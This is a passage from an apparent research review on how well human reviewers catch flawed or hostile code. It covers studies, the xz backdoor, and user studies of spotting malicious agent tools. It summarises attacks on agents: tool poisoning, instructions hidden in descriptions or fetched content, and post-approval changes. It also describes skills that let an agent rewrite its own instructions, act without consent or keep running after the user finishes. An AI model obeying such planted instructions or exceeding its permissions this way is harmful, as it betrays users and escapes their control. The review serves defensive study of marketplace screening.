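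Researchers also study mental effort by tracking eye movements. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) measures the number and length of developers' fixations as they review patches. Fixations are pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye rests on one spot. Longer fixations usually indicate harder processing, but the number of fixations is more ambiguous. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) explains that a high count may mean that someone is exploring widely, while heavy mental load can reduce the count. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which developers' mental workload changed when they knew the origin of the code they were checking.

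*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an older eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues, in which people who spent too little time on a first scan of the whole program took longer to find defects. A later replication supported this result. *GazePrinter* (2026) tested whether it helps to show newcomers to a codebase where experts had looked. The newcomers were not significantly faster, more accurate or less burdened than a control group. However, they were trying to understand the code rather than find defects in it, so such a display might still help reviewers.

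### Comments that are already there

In most code review tools, reviewers can see one another's comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, suspected that a comment about one type of bug could prime reviewers to look for more bugs of that type and overlook others.

The researchers tested this with 85 developers and two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of the same type and one of a different type. Some participants saw a comment pointing out one of the paired bugs, and the researchers recorded whether they found the other two. In the first change, the comment pointed out a crash that occurs when the program receives an empty value. Reviewers tend to ignore this risk because they assume another part of the program has checked for it. In the second change, the comment pointed out an ordinary logic error.

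| Bug still to be found | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: the other empty-value bug | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: the bug of a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: the other logic bug | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: the bug of a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The difference is significant only in the first row, where it is about as large as the effect of security instructions in the registration experiment by Braz and colleagues. Here too, a reminder seems to have led reviewers to use knowledge they already had. The comment about logic errors helped much less, presumably because reviewers were already looking for those.

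Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers without distracting them. There is strong evidence that comments remind reviewers, at least of the neglected bug, but weaker evidence that they don't distract, because each group had only about 20 people. In the first change, people who saw the comment had a detection rate for the other type of bug that was 15 percentage points lower, and a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance in groups that small.

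All the comments in the experiment were correct. A comment that wrongly reassures the reviewer could have the opposite effect, and such comments may now come from AI reviewers too. Still, a marketplace could reasonably show its reviewers an example of a harm they tend to forget, such as a tool that requests far more of the conversation than it needs.

### When almost everything is harmless

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

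Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% when the cases appeared among ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. The images were the same, so the difficulty of the cases cannot explain the difference.

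The misses have at least two explanations. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that when targets are rare, people usually report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Both explanations could apply to a reviewer who has just read a hundred harmless manifests.

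According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, people have little voluntary control over the tendency to miss rare targets, so trying harder is apparently not enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This also raised the false alarm rate. Seeded test items (known bad but harmless items placed in a review queue) are similar, though the breast-screening study *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

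Some types of target are also rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been hard to see. If the pattern carries over, marketplace reviewers who often reject tools for misleading descriptions could still be poor at noticing a kind of attack they meet once a year.

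### Phishing email and code

Phishing email tricks people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. It is a closer comparison to written manifests than luggage images are, because people have to read it and judge the sender's intentions. The evidence on phishing is mixed.

Sawyer and Hancock gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. But the sample was only 33 students, as the security company Kaspersky points out, and someone in the 1% group would have seen three attacks. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) concluded that both a low prevalence of phishing and a heavy load of messages can influence how people classify email. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels and were overconfident.

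In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails and attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The study may have had too little data, or the effect may be weaker when people judge one short message at a time. Rare targets encourage people searching a crowded image to stop early, but a short email leaves them less to miss by stopping.

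The experiments by Braz, Fregnan, Baum, Spadini and their colleagues cannot show whether the prevalence effect occurs in code review, because every participant reviewed defective code. Baum and colleagues say researchers should investigate whether the high density of defects in such experiments is a problem. One of their participants remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". If the effect does occur, all of these experiments overstate how much reviewers would catch in ordinary work.

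Code reviewers may miss more defects when defects are rare, because they decide for themselves when they have looked long enough and most of what they read is harmless. But people who judge vague categories sometimes respond to rarity by widening the category and flagging things they would once have let pass. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. "Suspicious tool description" is a fairly vague category, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a bad one for weeks might start objecting to ordinary marketing language.

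### Predictions about long manifests and rare attacks

Baum's results suggest that reviewers will catch a harmful sentence in a manifest of about 500 lines roughly half as often as in one of about 30. Researchers could test this by placing the same sentence in manifests of both lengths, near the beginning for some reviewers and near the end for others. The sentence should be harder to catch near the end, especially if reviewers have to work out why it is harmful.

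The evidence is weaker for the prediction that reviewers will spend less time on items late in their queue and catch somewhat fewer of the harmful ones. Fregnan's position effect occurred within a single review, and Baum's participants found swapped values as often in their last review as in the one before. Randomly assigning manifests to early and late places in the queue would show whether the effect exists. The prediction about length would be wrong if reviewers who could set their own pace caught the sentence equally often in short and long manifests.

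The prevalence effect implies that reviewers will miss a larger share of malicious tools when they are rare. To test this, researchers could give each reviewer 100 manifests, of which 50 are harmful for the first group and only one is harmful for the second. That one manifest should appear at the same position in both groups' queues, so that only the manifests around it differ. If half the first group caught it, about 170 reviewers per group would be enough to reliably detect a fall to 35% in the second.

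The second group should miss it more often and flag a smaller share of the harmless manifests. The phishing results conflict, so the direction of the effect is easier to predict than its size. Equal detection rates in a test this large would count against a strong prevalence effect in manifest review. If the second group flagged a larger share of the harmless manifests, concept change would be the better explanation, and the marketplace's problem would be false alarms.

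## What code review missed in working software projects

In a working project, reviewers usually know the code, most changes contain no serious flaw, and an occasional contributor may be hostile. Researchers can rarely plant flaws there, so they rely on old review comments and later bug reports, which show some of the flaws reviewers caught and some they missed.

### Security flaws in two Google projects

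Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires someone to review every change. When di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) studied it in *A security perspective on code review*, it also had more entries in the main public list of vulnerabilities than any other open-source product. They read 1,155 randomly chosen reviewer comments from 2014, and 11 of them, about 1%, raised a security problem.

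Eleven comments were too few to analyse, so the team searched for words such as "password" and "overflow". This produced 9,765 comments, 71 of which had caught a real flaw that the author then fixed. To find flaws that reviewers had missed, the team started from vulnerabilities published in 2015 and traced 114 of them back to the reviews that had approved the faulty code. (The paper's abstract has the 71 and the 114 the wrong way round.)

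In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) did something similar for Chromium OS, an operating system built around the browser. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They then used later bug reports to identify 374 in which reviewers had missed one. Some types of defect appeared almost entirely in one of these two groups.

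| Type of defect in Chromium OS | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Clashes between parts that run at the same time | 182 | 23 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a size | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failure to control who has access | 8 | 58 |
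| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines, and to miss those that require running the program or understanding much more of it. Reviewers can learn the names of dangerous functions, but a missing check leaves no code to recognise, so they have to think of the check themselves and notice that it isn't there. The holiday experiment by Braz and colleagues showed a similar difference between a familiar flaw and one that reviewers had to work out.

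The study's method probably exaggerated the 53 to 0 split. The search terms included the names of specific dangerous functions, so comments about them were easy to find, but there was no equally precise term for a missing input check. A dangerous function that reviewers missed might also have been recorded as the memory error it later caused.

The browser study supports part of the pattern. Di Biase and colleagues found 8 reviews that caught a flaw in the group they call "C++ catastrophes", which includes using memory after the program has released it, and 33 such flaws that reviewers had missed. This surprised them because they thought a reviewer could check for such errors by looking at little more than the changed code. The explanation from Paul and colleagues seems better, since whether memory is still valid can depend on what distant parts of the program have already done. But the two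 studies' results differ for errors in which a program overruns the memory set aside for some data. Reviewers caught 6 and missed 18 in the browser, and caught 42 and missed 16 in the operating system, so only the very wide gaps in the table deserve much confidence.

### Why comment counts do not give a detection rate

The 1% figure doesn't measure how many security flaws got past Chromium's reviewers, so it can't show that they neglected security. Beller and others found, as di Biase and colleagues report, that about 75% of the changes arising from open-source reviews made the code easier to maintain, and only 25% affected what it did. Those percentages don't measure how many ordinary bugs the reviewers missed, either.

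Reviewers can catch a smaller fraction of security flaws even when a larger share of their comments concerns security. Suppose reviewers in each of two projects write 1,000 comments, including one for each security flaw they catch. In the first project, they catch all 5 flaws, so 0.5% of their comments concern security. In the second, they catch only 10 of 40 flaws, or 25%, but the share of security comments is 1%. The share would also fall if reviewers caught the same number of flaws but wrote more comments about spelling.

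Dividing the 71 flaws that Chromium reviewers caught by the total of 185 also doesn't give a valid detection rate (38%), because the counts of caught and missed flaws depend on how the researchers searched. More search words would have added to the flaws caught, and another year of published vulnerabilities would have added to those missed. For the same reason, the 516 and 374 reviews from Chromium OS don't imply a detection rate of 58%.

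Paul and colleagues ran a case-control study, a method from medicine in which researchers select people with and without a disease and compare their histories. Such a study can suggest which conditions are associated with a missed defect, but it can't measure how common misses are.

### Conditions that went with missed defects

Paul and colleagues tested whether features of the change, the people and the review predicted which reviews missed a defect. Nine features were statistically significant predictors.

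| More common when reviewers caught the defect | More common when reviewers missed it |
|---|---|
| The change was meant to fix a bug | The change touched more directories |
| The reviewer had done more of the file's past reviews | The reviewer had done more reviews overall |
| Author and reviewer had often reviewed each other | The file had already changed many times |
| The review took longer | The file received more comments |
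| The code was more complex | |

The number of directories was the strongest predictor. This is consistent with Baum and colleagues' experiment, in which reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes.

The result for reviewing experience is more surprising. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired, have less time for each review, or not gain security skills from ordinary reviewing. Projects may also send their hardest changes to their busiest reviewers. We can't tell from these records which explanation is right, but it matters because marketplace reviewers would do far more reviews than most developers.

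Review time is also hard to interpret. A review that catches a defect lasts longer partly because the author has to fix it. Telling reviewers to take longer might therefore help less than the association between longer reviews and caught defects suggests.

Di Biase and colleagues thought that adding reviewers might help, because 39 of the 71 flaws were found in reviews with more than two reviewers. But they did not report how many of all the reviews had more than two reviewers, so 39 may be no more than one would expect. In three cases, a reviewer called in a security expert, who then found the flaw, so some of the extra reviewers may have been there because someone was already suspicious. In Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference, and Thompson and Wagner found a similar result across 3,126 projects. Choosing the right extra reviewer may be more useful than requiring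 a fixed number.

Paul and colleagues also cite Munaiah and others' analysis of the language in Chromium code reviews. Reviews that missed a vulnerability had a more positive tone and were less inquisitive, so friendly approval of a change is apparently a slightly bad sign for its security.

### What reviewers say they look for

In Braz and Bacchelli's survey of 182 developers, 23 said they looked for performance problems, while only 9 mentioned security unprompted. Yet 126 said their company or project made developers responsible for security during review. Only 21 had security experts review their changes, so most teams had no specialist to catch what an ordinary reviewer missed.

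Braz and Bacchelli interviewed ten developers, and seven thought security was the responsibility of another team or another part of the system. One, whose code was nearly all for internal use, thought about security "for like 3 seconds" before deciding there was nothing to worry about. Relying on another team is a reasonable way to save time if that team does check.

Eight survey respondents mentioned third-party libraries as a difficulty. A flaw in a library is often invisible during review because the team uses the library's code without maintaining it, and has to rely on the library's developers to have reviewed it.

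### How much code in popular packages anyone reviewed

Developers get such libraries from registries, which are public collections of packages that anyone can install. A registry is much like an agent tool marketplace, and its users also tend to assume that someone has checked what they install. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured how often someone had.

They took the ten most recent updates, as of late 2021, of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Their software traced each changed line to the project's repository, the public store of its code and history, and looked for evidence that someone other than the change's author had been involved. It could do this for 24,610 updates.

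| Share of the changed code that someone had reviewed | Updates |
|---|---|
| All of it | 11.0% |
| Some of it | 52.5% |
| None of it | 36.5% |

In the median update, someone had reviewed 27.2% of the changed code. The median was only 5.9% in npm, the main JavaScript package registry, but that may be too low because many npm packages contain program-converted code that the researchers could not trace.

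In another way, the figures overstate how much code was reviewed. Only 60% of the changes that Imtiaz and Williams counted as reviewed had gone through GitHub's review feature. They counted the rest because one account had written the change and another had merged or committed it, which doesn't show that the second person read it. The data are also five years old, and practices may have changed since. Still, these were among the most widely used packages, and less popular ones probably had fewer people to review them.

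Maintainers, the people who run a project, often reviewed outsiders' contributions but not one another's. This makes sense if the main worry is an incompetent stranger, but it gives no protection against a maintainer who turns hostile or loses control of their account.

When reviewers covered most but not all of an update, the unreviewed changes often affected only configuration or documentation. Skipping documentation is fairly safe in ordinary software because documentation doesn't run, but it is much riskier in an agent tool, where a skill consists largely of documentation that the agent follows.

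Imtiaz and Williams also compared the published packages with their repositories. In 20.1% of updates, the package contained at least one file that was not in the repository. Most of these files had innocent explanations, such as being the output of a build program or a local file that a developer had probably included by accident. But someone who reviewed the repository would not have seen them. Because such files are so common, finding one is not much of a warning.

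### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024 an attacker exploited both gaps, the trusted maintainer and the difference between the repository and the published package. The target was xz Utils, a set of compression programs found in many Linux systems. On 29 March, Freund (2024) announced in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the two newest releases of xz Utils contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. The backdoor interfered with the program that handles remote logins. Freund had not established exactly what it allowed, but thought it would probably give some form of access without a normal login.

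The attacker used the name Jia Tan and had spent more than two years gaining influence. The Intercept (2024) reports that Tan had contributed to the project since at least late 2021. According to an Ars Technica account that Schneier quotes in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Tan submitted a change in 2022, and soon afterwards someone called Jigar Kumar complained that the project's longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow to release updates. Kumar had never posted on the project's mailing list before, and several other newcomers joined in. Collin was working alone and unpaid, and Tan was an obvious source of help.

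The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that Tan was announcing plans for the next release by September 2022 and joined the project's organisation on GitHub in October. In November, Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached them both, and the project's introductory file named both as maintainers. On 30 December, Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, which Tan, as a maintainer, could do without anyone's approval.

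The attack depended on material that people rarely read. The larger part was in the repository, where anyone could have opened it, but it was disguised as compressed data for testing the software. Such a file looks like meaningless characters to a person, and damaged or strange files are normal in the tests of a compression program. Freund noticed that the tests in the first bad release didn't use these files. The part that activated the backdoor was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that projects publish for others to build from, so someone who had read every line of code in the repository would not have seen it.

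Collin wrote in *xz backdoor* (2024) that Tan had created and signed both bad archives. A digital signature shows who made a file, and these signatures correctly identified Tan, who was both the attacker and an authorised maintainer.

Freund found the backdoor through its side effects. Over several weeks, remote logins on a test version of the Debian operating system had used too much processing power, and a tool for finding memory errors had produced odd warnings. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who was "not a security researcher", first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then discovered that the problem came from xz itself. Few Linux systems had adopted the bad releases by then, and most that had were pre-release versions.

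The xz attack is evidence that an attacker who can choose will avoid review. It is not evidence that reviewers are bad at recognising hostile code, because no second person had to approve these changes. An earlier change by the same account comes closer to a failure of review. In 2021, the account replaced a safe function in another project, libarchive, with one that developers had long considered less secure. The change was in ordinary readable code, and according to the same Ars Technica article, no one noticed at the time. It looks suspicious in hindsight, though nobody has shown that it was part of the same plan.

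### Linux developers re-read 435 changes

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has many more reviewers. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested them without their consent by sending five proposed changes (patches) under false names. Reviewers rejected three patches as incorrect and accepted one whose code turned out to be valid. A maintainer ignored the fifth, which the researchers described as a genuine fix, because developers had by then realised the sender's name was false.

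The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) that review had "worked as intended". That fairly describes what happened to these patches, and this is one of the few recorded cases in which reviewers stopped deliberately bad code. But the board was judging its own community, and there were only three invalid patches, one of them a copy of an earlier bad patch that developers already knew. Reviewers who detect only 37% of bad patches would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

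A later re-review of the university's patches produced better evidence. In April 2021, people at the university sent a new group of poor-quality patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment, so he stopped accepting the university's work and began a re-review of everything the project had accepted from it. Developers re-read 435 changes, including some the university's researchers had sent from other addresses.

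| Result of the re-review | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or removed by other developers | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they affected was gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| **Total** | **435** |

The 39 include the accepted test patch, which had valid code but was removed by the kernel project because its sender had used a false name. Excluding that patch, 64 changes were incorrect, or 15% of the total. Other developers had already dealt with 25 of them during normal work, and 38 remained in place until the scandal prompted a second review.

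The flaws found in the re-review were unintentional. Kees Cook (2021), a board member, wrote in a follow-up message that a post by Kroah-Hartman could have separated them more clearly from the intentional ones. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the board's findings, except that the board had missed one account, from which a visiting student had sent four more patches.

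The 15% is the share of accepted changes that were wrong. To calculate a detection rate, we would also need to know how many incorrect patches from the university the reviewers had rejected over the years. "Incorrect" also covers all kinds of faults, including many that an attacker could not use. But the re-review shows that experienced reviewers, in one of the world's most closely watched projects, had approved dozens of faulty changes from known contributors. The re-review took a lot of work. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board's report thanked 85 developers for their help.

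### The attacks that nobody has found

One engineer discovered the xz backdoor while investigating a half-second delay. A faster backdoor might have spread to many computers and remained secret. There could be other undiscovered backdoors, and lists of known attacks would not include them.

Attacks that reviewers stop are also likely to be missing from the record of known attacks. One of the Linux reviewers assumed the sender of a bad patch was a beginner and suggested ways to improve the patch. If the researchers had never published their work, that patch would have looked like any other failed contribution. The known attacks are therefore mainly those that got through review and then attracted attention.

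Suppose attackers submit 100 hostile changes to software projects. Reviewers reject 60 of them without realising that they are attacks. The other 40 get in, and someone later discovers 10 of these. The public record would then contain 10 attacks, all approved by reviewers, so review would seem never to work even though it had stopped 60% of the attacks. The record would be the same if reviewers had approved all 100 changes and someone had later discovered 10 of them.

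One commenter in the LWN discussion argued that a bad actor who kept quiet would most likely never be caught. The rejected Minnesota patches are slight evidence against this, since reviewers stopped them without knowing they were part of an experiment. Otherwise, the public record can't show whether the commenter was right.

The known cases are also unrepresentative of how attacks behave, because an attack that slows a computer or causes errors is easier to discover than one with no visible effects. An agent tool that did its advertised job and also quietly copied some of the user's data might never give anyone a reason to investigate.

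The same bias affects the two Chromium studies, because a missed flaw could enter their data only after someone had found it. The Linux re-review avoids much of this bias, since developers re-read all the accepted changes they could trace to the group, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They could still have overlooked flaws on the second reading.

### A prediction about what reviewers will leave unread

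Reviewers of agent tools will probably read the name and main description of a new tool from an unknown publisher. They will be much less likely to read the supporting files in a skill's folder, such as reference documents, examples, test data and scripts. They will also tend to skip machine-generated or compressed code, and files that are in the installable package but not in the public repository. They will probably pay less attention to updates from a publisher with a good history than to a stranger's first submission, even when the changes are identical.

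To test this, researchers could give reviewers a set of skills and record which files they open. The researchers would add a harmless sentence that breaks the marketplace's rules, placing it in the main instruction file of some skills and in a reference document of others. Reviewers will probably catch the sentence much less often in the reference document, because most of them will never open it. Those who do open it should catch the sentence about as often as reviewers whose skills have it in the main file, provided that the two files are of similar length. If they catch it less often, reviewers both skip supporting material and are less suspicious of it when they read it.

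The researchers could also tell some reviewers that an update came from a newcomer and tell others that the same update came from an established publisher. The prediction is that the second group will open fewer files and finish sooner. It would be wrong if the publisher's history made no difference, or if reviewers opened reference documents nearly as often as main instruction files.

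## Studies of people asked to identify malicious agent tools

In a few small studies so far, researchers have shown people agent tools and asked which ones they would trust. Only one of these studies, *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025), counted how many known malicious tools each person found. The others help explain what people look at when they judge a tool and how often two people agree about the same tool.

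### Twenty people and thirteen servers

Song's team built an imitation marketplace offering 13 MCP servers, with descriptions, source code and set-up instructions. Nine servers were harmless, and the other four each used a different kind of attack. The last column of the table shows how many of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server could explain the attack at the end of the study.

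| Attack | What happens to the user | Could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Instructions in the server's own tool description make the agent misbehave | 5 |
| "Puppet" attack | One server's description makes the agent misuse a trusted tool from another server | 5 |
| Malicious outside content | An apparently harmless tool fetches content that contains instructions for the agent | 3 |
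| Malicious post-approval change | The server behaves well at first and turns harmful after an update | 1 |

The 20 participants were mostly developers, researchers and students. Six had a security role, and 18 knew at least something about MCP.

The researchers first asked participants to choose servers for an agent that plans trips, without mentioning that any were malicious. People chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious one. Someone who picked three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so the result suggests that people did nothing that would have screened them out. It doesn't show that the malicious servers were especially attractive. One participant admitted to concentrating on what the servers could do.

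The researchers then told everyone that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked which ones.

| Malicious servers found | People | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **23** |

The 20 people each had four malicious servers to find, and together they identified 23 out of a possible 80, or 29%. Someone who named four servers at random would identify 31% of the malicious ones on average.

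The participants weren't all guessing, though. If they had been, we would expect three or four people to find none of the malicious servers and about one to find three or more. Instead, eight found none and three found three or more. A few people evidently could tell the servers apart, while many others chose wrongly or named fewer than four. Song and colleagues don't report how many servers each person named, so we can't calculate a false alarm rate. Nineteen participants had little confidence in their answers and thought they might have missed malicious servers or flagged harmless ones.

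### Security training and other experience

The six people with a security role found 13 of a possible 24 malicious servers (54%), and the other 14 people found 10 of 56 (18%). If role were unrelated to score, a gap this wide in the same direction would appear only once or twice in 100 random shuffles of the roles. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because one of the six found all four servers and another found none.

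Years of experience in software or AI poorly predicted how well people spotted malicious servers, as in the Zurich holiday experiment. People with one to three years of experience found 40% of the malicious servers, and people with three to five years found 13%. This is partly because four of the ten people in the less experienced group had security roles.

Even the security specialists may do worse in a real marketplace, where malicious tools are presumably much rarer. In the study, nearly a third of the servers were malicious, and participants knew how many to look for. But they also knew the site was a simulation, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own data.

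The sample is also unusual. Song's team recruited through university mailing lists and research institutes, then asked participants to recommend others. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to bring in people with similar training and habits. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary users would probably do worse, because they depend more on the descriptions.

More skill would help only a little with the server that changes after approval. A reader can notice that a server downloads a fresh copy of itself whenever it starts, but cannot read an update that the attacker hasn't written yet.

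Sixteen participants thought marketplaces should act as gatekeepers, and at least 14 said that assurances such as star ratings and verified badges made them more trusting and less vigilant. The researchers had already tested such assurances by submitting a server with a simulated attack to three real marketplaces. All three accepted it, although its documentation openly described the simulation, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". The label was literally true because the server did nothing harmful, but a person who had read the documentation would presumably have asked questions before applying it.

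### Checking the code and overlooking the instructions

Fourteen of the 20 participants relied mainly on the source code when they tried to identify the malicious servers. They looked for file access, outside connections and disguised code, as a careful developer would with any unfamiliar program. Even participants with relevant experience showed little awareness that a tool's description could contain an attack.

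A newer study found much the same habit in a classroom. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, describe an exercise for 22 cybersecurity students, 12 of them undergraduates. The students examined three skills and recommended approving each one, requiring changes or rejecting it. Every skill came with a harmless script, and the risk was in the instruction file:

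- A skill for remembering assignment requirements told the agent to add text to the skill's own instructions, which could change how the agent behaved in later sessions.
- A skill for routine maintenance let the agent act without asking for consent each time.
- A skill for to-do reminders kept the agent running after the user had finished work.

The students knew how to review code, but when they found nothing wrong with a script, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. The instructor had to point them to what the skill's instructions would allow the agent to do.

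Eleven students answered surveys before and after the exercise. Beforehand, seven said they would rely partly on other people's judgement, for example by checking where software came from or whether someone had reviewed it. Only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Yet of the four abilities in the survey, they felt most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill. Their average confidence in this ability rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5 after the exercise. The increase may reflect learning, but Wen and colleagues did not collect the students' recommendations as data, so nobody knows whether their decisions improved.

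In both results, technically trained people seem to look for danger in a tool's code and treat its main description as documentation, though they may well read it. This is almost the opposite of part of an earlier prediction, based on the record of working software projects, which suggested that reviewers would read a new tool's main description and neglect its scripts. A marketplace that hires developers as reviewers should probably tell them that, for an agent, the instruction file is part of the program.

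### Two experts and 359 flagged skills

In the studies by Song and Wen, the researchers knew which items were harmful because they had created them, but reviewers of real skills do not know this in advance. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, used an automatic detector to select 359 suspicious skills from about 135,000 in three marketplaces. Two members of the team, with three and five years of experience in computer security, then independently read all 359 in full without running them.

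| Verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious, with obvious intent | 49 |
| Malicious, disguised as something useful | 82 |
| Offensive or dual-use | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |
| **Total** | **359** |

The offensive or dual-use skills were mostly security testing tools, which can attack other systems but do not attack the person who installs them. The disguised skills included a supposed backup service that uploaded the user's private keys.

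The two experts could not settle on a verdict for 121 skills, or 34%. The paper mentions a standard measure of their agreement but omits its value. Some disagreement is understandable, because the same text can be honest or malicious depending on facts outside it. For example, an honest backup service and a skill that steals data can both upload private files. To tell them apart, a reader has to know who controls the destination and whether the user agreed to send the files there.

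The results depend heavily on how the disputed skills are counted. Etteib and colleagues report that 83% of the detector's flags were correct (131 of 158), but this excludes both the disputed and the dual-use skills. The experts confirmed 36% of all 359 flagged skills as malicious. That share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious, and 92% if the dual-use skills counted as well.

A reviewer's detection rate would be just as uncertain. Suppose a reviewer flags all 131 confirmed skills and 60 of the disputed ones. The detection rate is 100% if the disputed skills are all harmless and 76% if they are all malicious.

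Experts would probably disagree less than a third of the time in an ordinary queue. The detector had picked out suspicious skills, whereas most submissions to a marketplace are presumably harmless and easier to judge. The experts also knew that every skill had been flagged, which may have made them more likely to judge skills malicious. Because they read only flagged skills, we can't tell from their verdicts how many malicious ones they would have missed in the rest of the marketplace.

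### Labels that change on a second reading

Another team's review may overturn even a published verdict. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reported 157 malicious skills, which its researchers had confirmed by checking how the skills behaved. Yang, Ying and colleagues (*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026) later reviewed the same 157 by hand and also rechecked 193 distinct skills from another collection.

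| Verdict on rechecking | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 (61%) | 148 (77%) |
| Benign | 34 (22%) | 19 (10%) |
| Suspicious or risky | 28 (18%) | 26 (13%) |
| **Total** | **157** | **193** |

Yang's team judged the developer's intent separately from the harm the skill could do. They labelled a skill malicious if its developer meant to compromise the user, and suspicious if the intent was unclear. Skills with legitimate intent were labelled risky if they could still cause harm, and benign if the team found no harmful behaviour. The three classroom skills from Wen's exercise would be risky under this scheme, since each had a real use but gave the agent too much freedom.

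Different definitions may account for many of the changed labels, but they don't show which team was right about the 34 skills that went from malicious to benign. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combined 13 public sources, also had to deal with skills that carried conflicting labels.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting harmful items themselves, as Song's team did, though planted attacks may not resemble real ones. Running a skill gives reviewers evidence they can't get from reading it, but as the 157 skills show, a record of behaviour doesn't always settle what the developer intended. It may be more practical for marketplaces to stop asking reviewers for a single verdict. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates a skill's risky capabilities from its developer's intent. A reviewer who can't tell whether a backup skill is meant to steal data can still establish that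 it uploads private keys, and the marketplace can decide whether to allow that.

### Three annotators who nearly always agreed

People agree much more often when the question is only what a tool's developer claims it can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) mainly studied how people answer permission prompts, but also needed reliable labels for tools. Three annotators independently labelled 120 tools from 36 MCP servers. They recorded what kind of action each tool could take, such as reading, deleting or spending, whether it handled sensitive data, and whether its effects reached beyond the user's own environment.

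Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for the other two labels, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so easy cases alone don't explain the high scores.

The annotators had only each tool's name, description and input schema. They did not run the tools or read their code, and Yan did not test misleading descriptions. The annotators' agreement therefore shows that different people understood the descriptions in the same way, but it is not evidence that the descriptions were true.

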